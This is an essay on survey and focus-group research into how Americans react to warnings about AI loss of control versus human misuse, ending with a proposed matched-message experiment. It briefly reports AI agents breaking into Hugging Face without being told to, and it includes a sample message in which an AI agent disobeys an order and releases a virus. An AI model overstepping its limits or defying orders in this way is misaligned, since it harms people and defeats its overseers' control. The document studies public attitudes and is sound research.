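Engagious had not foreseen the need for a real example, so in July it wasn't simply confirming what it expected, which counts in the result's favor. By August, however, it had rewritten the script to fix a known weakness, and it then judged whether its own rewrite had worked.

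Engagious didn't test the Hugging Face story against a direct rebuttal. An opponent could reply that OpenAI had told the agents to hack something and had reduced their safeguards. Engagious did test a "techno-optimistic" script, but it made claims about AI's benefits and didn't address the story. Participants doubted that AI would transform health, food production and the economy, solve its own energy problem, or be an endlessly patient tutor for children. A more modest script might have done better, given the hopes for pandemic prevention in Seismic's five-country survey.

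### Naming a film and dismissing a danger

Someone who says rogue AI sounds like science fiction may mean that it is made up, or that a film helps them picture it.

Participants in the second round mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *Mission: Impossible*, *I, Robot*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The danger also became more credible to participants in that round, so a film reference is not a reliable sign that a message has failed. It is harder to tell whether the films helped. Engagious suggests that its script may have prompted the references by mentioning Hollywood, and it does not report whether the people who named films were the ones who changed their minds.

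Some of these films also fit the argument better than others. In *2001*, a spaceship's computer deceives the crew and kills most of them while pursuing the mission, which is a fair illustration of an AI system going beyond what people intended. In *Maximum Overdrive*, trucks and household machines come to life and attack people. A participant who thinks of *2001* has probably understood the loss-of-control argument better than one who thinks of *Maximum Overdrive*, but a count of film references would not show the difference.

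Most Americans have seen at least one film about AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of how people in eight countries see AI, cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *Terminator* and *I, Robot*. If both believers and skeptics tend to think of *Terminator*, we can't infer much about a person's view from the fact that they mention it.

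Interviews in Hungary support this. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest who studied nontechnical subjects. They asked the students to imagine very good and very bad futures with AI and, separately, to say what they thought would happen. Fifty of the 60 mentioned science fiction without prompting, but only six called it entirely unrealistic. Most thought science fiction films contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it.

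About a third of the students used films as shorthand. One answered the question about a very bad future with only "Like the Matrix!" Such references save explanation, but speaker and listener may remember different parts of a film.

A film reference can also weaken a warning even if people don't reject it. The students typically placed very bad futures 100 to 200 years away. Someone who thinks machines might take over in 2200 has little reason to call their representative this year. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble film plots, though their interviews didn't test this. A few students had reacted against the films' gloom by becoming more positive about AI.

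Experience with real AI seemed to change how students used the films. Half the interviews took place before ChatGPT's release and half after, and the later students relied less on science fiction. Some thought recent progress made the films more realistic, while others thought using AI had shown how much the films exaggerated. The Hugging Face story may have made science fiction seem more realistic to the Engagious participants by giving them an example from the previous month instead of a danger centuries away.

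The students were young and educated, and they were asked to imagine futures rather than judge warnings, so the numbers may not apply to American voters. People are also poor judges of what influences them. Of the eight students who said science fiction had not influenced them, seven brought it up unprompted.

### The reasons people gave in 2023

If sounding like science fiction were a major reason people reject warnings about AI, those people should mention it fairly often. In 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The group's *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyzes the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed, out of 1,101 recruited through Prolific. The researchers sorted the explanations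 by theme, and one explanation could count under several.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 123 |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 74 |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% | 17 |
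| The fears are science fiction | 2.9% | 10 |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | 2 |

Only about ten people mentioned science fiction, fewer than 1% of everyone surveyed. Allowing for sampling error, the true share among people who disagree could be between 1.6% and 5.3%, still well below the top three reasons. Some of the ten dismissed the danger as science fiction, while others thought films had made other people afraid.

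The count probably misses some people with the same reaction, because Rethink Priorities coded only what respondents explicitly wrote. One answer it lists under human control refers to "catastrophic fairy tales", which is much the same complaint, though it doesn't mention science fiction. Rethink Priorities also cautions that the reasons people give may be rationalizations. For example, a respondent might think of *Terminator*, feel slightly embarrassed, and write instead that climate change is more urgent.

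The wording of the statement may also have kept the number low. The statement is a single sentence about extinction and doesn't mention machines escaping or seizing power. A typical loss-of-control message describes those events, so it gives readers more reason to think of a film.

The other objections are more useful to a campaigner, and those about control and capability apply directly to the loss-of-control argument. Some respondents believed that a computer can do only what people program it to do, and one didn't see why someone couldn't just shut it off. The Hugging Face story is a better reply to these objections than an executive's warning, because the agents did something nobody had told them to do. It also helps with the objection that AI isn't a threat yet, which one respondent in 2023 supported by complaining about Siri's dictation.

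The story is less effective against the two most common objections. Someone who thinks climate change matters more can be alarmed by the break-in and still think so. A break-in at a software company is also far less severe than human extinction, so a person who rejected the extinction argument in 2023 has no strong reason to accept it now.

A misuse message avoids some of these objections because a terrorist would want an AI that stays under human control and does only what people tell it. One respondent who considered the extinction risk overblown thought that governments using AI on their own people were a greater danger than a rogue AI. Another described AI as a tool that people can use for harm. Rethink Priorities did not count how many respondents thought this way, and a statement about misuse would have drawn its own objections.

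### Do films make AI takeover seem unreal?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* makes the strongest claim about the harm films do. Trippenbach and colleagues grant that *The Matrix*, *Terminator* and *Ex Machina* help people picture a loss of control. But they argue that the films' charismatic heroes and killer robots may lead audiences to group AI takeover with superhero villains instead of seeing it as a subject for serious debate.

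The claim is plausible, but their message test can't support it, because respondents never rated how realistic the messages seemed. The paper also cites polls in which about 60% of people are concerned about loss-of-control scenarios. Concern might have been higher without Hollywood films, but they haven't led most people to dismiss the danger.

According to the same paper, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, had the opposite effect and raised public concern about nuclear weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues think it worked because people knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, films may make a danger seem unreal mainly when nothing like it has happened. After a real incident, an AI film could then help people picture the danger instead of giving them a reason to dismiss it. This fits what Engagious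 saw in August, although the Hugging Face break-in was a far smaller precedent than Hiroshima.

The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested the effect of film images more directly in a survey experiment on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. They describe in Good Authority how they surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's views. They also asked which science-fiction films and shows people had seen, putting this question before the ones about weapons for half the sample and after them for the other half.

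Neither the label nor the early reminder of films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. With about 500 people in each half, the experiment would usually have detected a difference of 0.18 standard deviations, so any average effect of the reminder was probably small. In an earlier survey, Carpenter likewise found that support for a campaign against the weapons didn't depend on whether its name included "killer robots".

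People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if the film questions came first. If films made the danger seem unreal, one would expect the opposite. But people who already worry about machines may choose to watch more films about them. In open-ended answers, few respondents gave science fiction as a reason for their fears, much as few gave it as a reason for disagreement in 2023.

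The experiment still doesn't settle the main claim, because it measured opposition to autonomous weapons rather than whether people found the danger realistic. These weapons are also easier to believe in than a superintelligence, and people build and deploy them on purpose, so they fall somewhere between misuse and loss of control.

Nobody appears to have published a test that asks how realistic people find both loss-of-control and misuse messages. Misuse messages may also remind people of films, since a stolen virus is a standard thriller plot. One title from the Engagious groups, *Mission: Impossible*, is ambiguous because the second film in the series is about an engineered virus, while two recent ones are about a rogue AI that governments and criminals want to control. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* treats Hollywood as a handicap for warnings of AI takeover, but not for warnings about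 weapons.

Misuse arguments may have an advantage because people know of real terrorists, while few had heard of an AI system that attacked anyone on its own. That advantage should shrink as more people hear of incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. But in September, two months after the break-in, more Americans still worried about people using AI than about AI acting alone.

### Support for policies without fear of catastrophe

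A warning that sounds like science fiction might not cost a campaigner much support for regulation. In the first round, Engagious found that participants backed six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks:

- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis.
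- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would have more say over data centers.

People can want several of these policies for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, such as a say over data centers because of their electricity bills, or tighter export controls because of China. The finding also doesn't show that the warnings had no effect, because no group heard about the policies without the rest of the script. Support may have been high from the start, as it was for independent safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll.

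Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to the idea of "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Liberals were more willing, but some feared that companies would ignore the rules or that officials would enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

Conservatives were also more worried than liberals that other countries, especially China, would get AI chips and use them against the United States. This is a fear of misuse by a hostile state. Some conservative men objected that U.S. rules would not restrain China, though most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

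None of the six policies would stop AI development. Participants who supported incident reports and a kill switch without fearing catastrophe might have wanted a much stronger reason to support a pause, and their support for one may depend a good deal on whether rogue AI seems real to them.

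## Why the messages are not matched and what a fair test requires

In six studies that put AI acting on its own next to people misusing AI, misuse came out ahead on at least one measure.

| Study | What stood for loss of control | What stood for misuse | Did chance assign messages? | Outcome | Sample | Which side came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Second species, competent non-aligned agents, inferiority | Human non-alignment, catastrophic tools | Probably | Change in the stated chance of extinction or disempowerment | 500 Americans, about 45 per argument | Misuse, possibly by luck |
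| *From Catastrophic to Concrete* | Three messages on existential risk | Three messages on weapons of mass destruction | Only which four appeared together | Most and least compelling message | 1,063 US adults | Misuse |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Autonomous AI agents harming humanity | Humans using AI to harm humanity | No messages | Which concerns people more | 1,202 US adults | Misuse, 52% to 33% |
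| CBS News | AI acting on its own to harm people | People using AI to harm others | No messages | Worry about each | 2,051 US adults | Misuse |
| *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* | AI dystopia, collapse, extinction | Terrorist attack with a weapon made using AI | No messages | Likelihood and impact | 396 US voters | Misuse on likelihood, loss of control on impact |
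| Travis M. | Superintelligence | Misinformation, scams, authoritarian control | Only the length of descriptions | Concern from 0 to 4 | 403 Americans | Misuse |

The Quinnipiac sample size comes from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity* (2026), which gives a margin of error of 3.5 points.

The six results agree, but most of the studies share a weakness. Their misuse messages tend to be easier to picture, closer in time and more like things that have already happened than their loss-of-control messages. Repeating such a comparison doesn't cancel out the bias, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies had different weaknesses.

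### What else differs between the messages

Loss-of-control items often involve far more deaths than misuse items. The Seismic test compared extinction with weapons, and the 2023 survey of voters compared the end of civilization with a single attack. A higher toll makes a danger harder to believe in, and it may not make people care much more, since psychologists have found that people value each life less as the number at risk grows. Quinnipiac avoided this problem by using the phrase "harm to humanity" in both options. AI Impacts largely avoided it by presenting every argument as a reason AI might threaten humanity.

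The AI Impacts arguments differ in how much a reader has to accept. In Grace and Young's list, the argument about competent non-aligned agents takes about 80 words, and the one about catastrophic tools takes about 50. The longer argument includes a prediction that humans "won't figure out" how to give AI systems goals compatible with human welfare. The shorter one starts from the milder claim that there "appear" to be other technologies that would endanger humanity. A skeptic has less to object to in the shorter argument, for reasons unrelated to who causes the harm.

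Concreteness probably matters most in the Seismic test. The researchers made their messages roughly equal in length, but a bomb or a virus is easier to picture than a superintelligence. The same problem affects the Engagious focus groups, where a detailed story about a real break-in replaced general warnings.

An experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia suggests that vividness can raise concern even when the danger stays the same. The researchers wrote short stories about four AI risks: biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another with statistics on the scale of the problem. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one story.

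All the stories raised concern, but those about individuals raised it more. The difference was 0.06 points on the rating scale (*p* = 0.016), which, with about 900 people per version, is roughly 0.11 standard deviations. That is small, but the difference between two serious arguments about AI could easily be as small. A misuse message could therefore raise more concern than a loss-of-control message just because its writer included a victim.

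Participants also rated the stories about individuals as more vivid. In a statistical analysis, vividness accounted for 0.04 of the 0.06 points, and whether the risk felt controllable accounted for almost none. The researchers varied the victim rather than vividness, so some other quality of those stories could explain the effect.

None of the four risks was loss of control. But the most compelling story, about a person harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed, was the only one set in a hypothetical future rather than taken from a news report. A danger can be vivid before it has happened, so a writer could tell the same kind of story about loss of control.

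Research on COVID-19 messages also suggests that specific messages draw more interest. In a Facebook field study of about 222,000 people, advertisements that placed the risk in a specific scenario got the highest click-through rates in every demographic group. In a follow-up experiment with 4,233 people, specific messages raised interest in learning about the risk, while messages about the reader personally did not. Lack of detail may therefore explain the failure of extinction messages better than lack of personal reference, which Trippenbach and colleagues cite as a partial cause.

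The voter survey asked how likely each scenario was within a decade or two, so a voter who was sure that AI would take over in 2070 had to rate a takeover as unlikely. Quinnipiac and CBS set no period, which let respondents compare scams happening now with a takeover they expected much later.

The misuse messages in the Quinnipiac, CBS and Clearer Thinking surveys include a human culprit. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, a psychology paper on why people do more for identified victims than for statistical ones, notes that perceived risk can depend on how prominent blame is, and that blame is clearer after a harm has occurred than before. Past attacks may therefore make the culprit in a misuse message more effective, because readers already know whom to blame. The catastrophic tools argument in the AI Impacts survey gains less from this because it doesn't mention an attacker.

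Familiarity also helped the misuse items in the Seismic and Clearer Thinking studies. Most participants in the Clearer Thinking study had probably received a scam call, but none had any experience of superintelligence.

The messenger is an obvious problem in the Engagious groups, because the script dropped the company leaders when it added the Hugging Face story. It may also have affected the September polls, even though their questions named no messenger. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026), 69% said they had kept up with reports that leading AI firms wanted development to slow down. People who distrust those firms' leaders, as most Americans do, may have discounted the danger of rogue AI for that reason.

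### A worked example

A fair test would keep these features the same and vary the argument. It could randomly assign people to five groups.

| | 3,000 deaths | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss of control** | 1,560 people | 1,560 people |
| **Misuse** | 1,560 people | 1,560 people |

The fifth group, also 1,560 people, would read a placebo. Pairing each argument with each of two death tolls would show whether people reject the idea of loss of control itself or only the claim of extinction that usually accompanies it.

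This is a possible misuse message for the less severe level:

> Security researchers say this could happen within five years. A terrorist group orders an AI agent that runs a laboratory to release a deadly virus. The agent follows its orders and releases the virus in Chicago. Three thousand people die, including Ruth, a 71-year-old school bus driver.

And the matching loss-of-control message:

> Security researchers say this could happen within five years. An AI agent runs a drug company's laboratory. The company orders it to destroy a deadly virus. The agent ignores the order and releases the virus in Chicago. Three thousand people die, including Ruth, a 71-year-old school bus driver.

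The messages differ in four words and have the same source, date, place, weapon, death toll and victim. For the extinction level, only the last sentence of each would change, so that the virus kills everyone on Earth, including Ruth.

The placebo would also be framed as a warning from researchers, and it would match the arguments in length and detail. It might describe an AI agent that writes a hit song, which Ruth hears on her bus. Each argument's result would be its margin over the placebo, as in the AI Impacts survey.

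In the Harvard survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, most newcomers raised their estimate of the risk, while none of the self-described experts did and 20% of them lowered it. This is a reason to record how much people already know about AI. If one argument worked better on newcomers and the other on people who follow AI closely, the overall average could hide the difference.

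After reading, every group would answer the same questions in the same order:

1. How likely is AI to cause a disaster within 20 years, and how bad would it be?
2. Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards?
3. Should companies have to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety?
4. Does the text sound like science fiction?

The second question is about a mild policy and the third about a demanding one. Since 86% of Americans already support safety standards, the second question needs a scale for strength of support instead of a yes or no. None of the questions is about whether the text is "compelling", because a reader can find a text about music compelling without becoming more worried.

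The science-fiction question matters because people who talk to the public about AI often hear that the risks sound like science fiction. Wilson, for example, was struck by how hard it was to get friends and family to take catastrophic risks seriously rather than see them as "far-fetched science fiction". The question comes last so that it doesn't suggest the objection to people who hadn't thought of it. People who read the misuse message have to answer it too, since a terrorist with a virus may remind them of a film. The placebo group's answers would show how many people call any story with an AI agent in it science fiction.

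*Governing Artificial Intelligence* has two questions, answered on a scale from 1 to 7, that a researcher could ask before showing the messages: whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to human society, and whether it requires regulation. They are too general to be good final outcomes, since a reader newly afraid of a virus might still think of AI as mostly an opportunity. As starting measures, they would make the test more precise, and if they correlated with the later answers at 0.5, it would need about a quarter fewer people for the same precision. Asking the final questions twice would be riskier, because people may repeat their first answer to seem consistent.

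### How many people and how many messages

Suppose 50% of people support the demanding policy after one argument and 55% after the other. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* ≈ 7.84 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.84 is the square of 2.80, the number of standard errors a true difference has to equal. For proportions of 0.50 and 0.55, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560.

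That calculation is enough for comparing two texts but not two arguments, because some texts are more persuasive than others whatever they argue. Suppose loss of control and misuse are equally persuasive on average, but individual messages for each vary around that average with a standard deviation of 3 points of support. With *m* messages per argument, the choice of messages alone gives the measured difference between the arguments a standard error of 3 × √(2/*m*) points, which adding respondents doesn't reduce.

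| Messages per argument | Standard error from the choice of messages | Chance that equally persuasive arguments end up at least 5 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 points | 24% |
| 3 | 2.4 points | 4% |
| 6 | 1.7 points | 0.4% |
| 12 | 1.2 points | under 0.01% |

The last column assumes unlimited respondents, so it leaves out sampling error. Even without that error, a researcher who tested one message per argument would find a gap of 5 points or more about a quarter of the time when the arguments were equally good. The gap would be real and would appear again if someone retested the same two texts, but it would be a difference between those texts. The pair about the virus in Chicago therefore can't show that misuse is a better argument than loss of control, however many people read it.

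The test therefore needs about twelve such pairs, preferably by several writers and about different harms, such as a power failure or an accidental missile launch. Slate Star Codex did something similar in 2016 by using four essays for one argument. Combining both death tolls gives each argument 3,120 readers, enough to detect a gap of about 5 points despite the variation between messages. Each text would have 130 readers, too few to rank the texts.

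The test would be worse at detecting whether the death toll changes the gap between the arguments. Sampling error alone would keep it from detecting changes smaller than about 7 points. If misuse led by 6 points at 3,000 deaths and by 2 points at extinction, the researcher probably could not tell that the lead had shrunk.

The test needs 7,800 people in all. Wilson paid about $1.57 per online recruit, so at that rate the test would cost roughly $12,000. A nationally representative sample would cost more, but the total is small compared with what a campaign could waste on the wrong message.

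### What matching costs

Matching messages makes them less like the ones campaigners would use. Readers already know what terrorists want, so the terrorists in the example need no explanation. But the loss-of-control version gives no reason why an AI agent told to destroy a virus would release it. A real loss-of-control message would probably include two sentences on how AI systems can end up with goals that nobody chose. Those sentences would make the message longer and more abstract, but without them much of the argument is missing.

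A human culprit is even harder to match, because misuse requires one. A writer could add a reckless executive to the loss-of-control message to give readers someone to blame, and many real messages do blame companies. But if that version did as well as the misuse message, the researcher wouldn't know whether people feared the AI or disliked the executive. It is better to leave this difference in and treat it as part of what the test measures.

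Matching death tolls raises a similar problem. Many people who worry about loss of control do so because they think it could be permanent. A story in which an AI agent kills 3,000 people and society recovers is closer to an industrial accident than to what they fear, so matching the messages at that death toll may not test their argument fairly.

Nearness and familiarity are harder to classify. Terrorists have used biological weapons before, and a campaigner who chooses the misuse argument can easily mention this. Matching the messages removes that advantage, which is right for a researcher who wants to know how much the culprit matters, but a campaigner choosing a leaflet wants to know which argument does better with all its natural advantages.

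Adding two more groups would help answer the campaigner's question. Supporters of each argument would write the best messages they could within a word limit, and another 1,560 people would read each set. If misuse did better in both comparisons, a campaigner could choose it with some confidence. If it did better only with the freely written messages, the difference would probably come from features such as vivid detail and recent examples, at least some of which someone writing about loss of control could copy.
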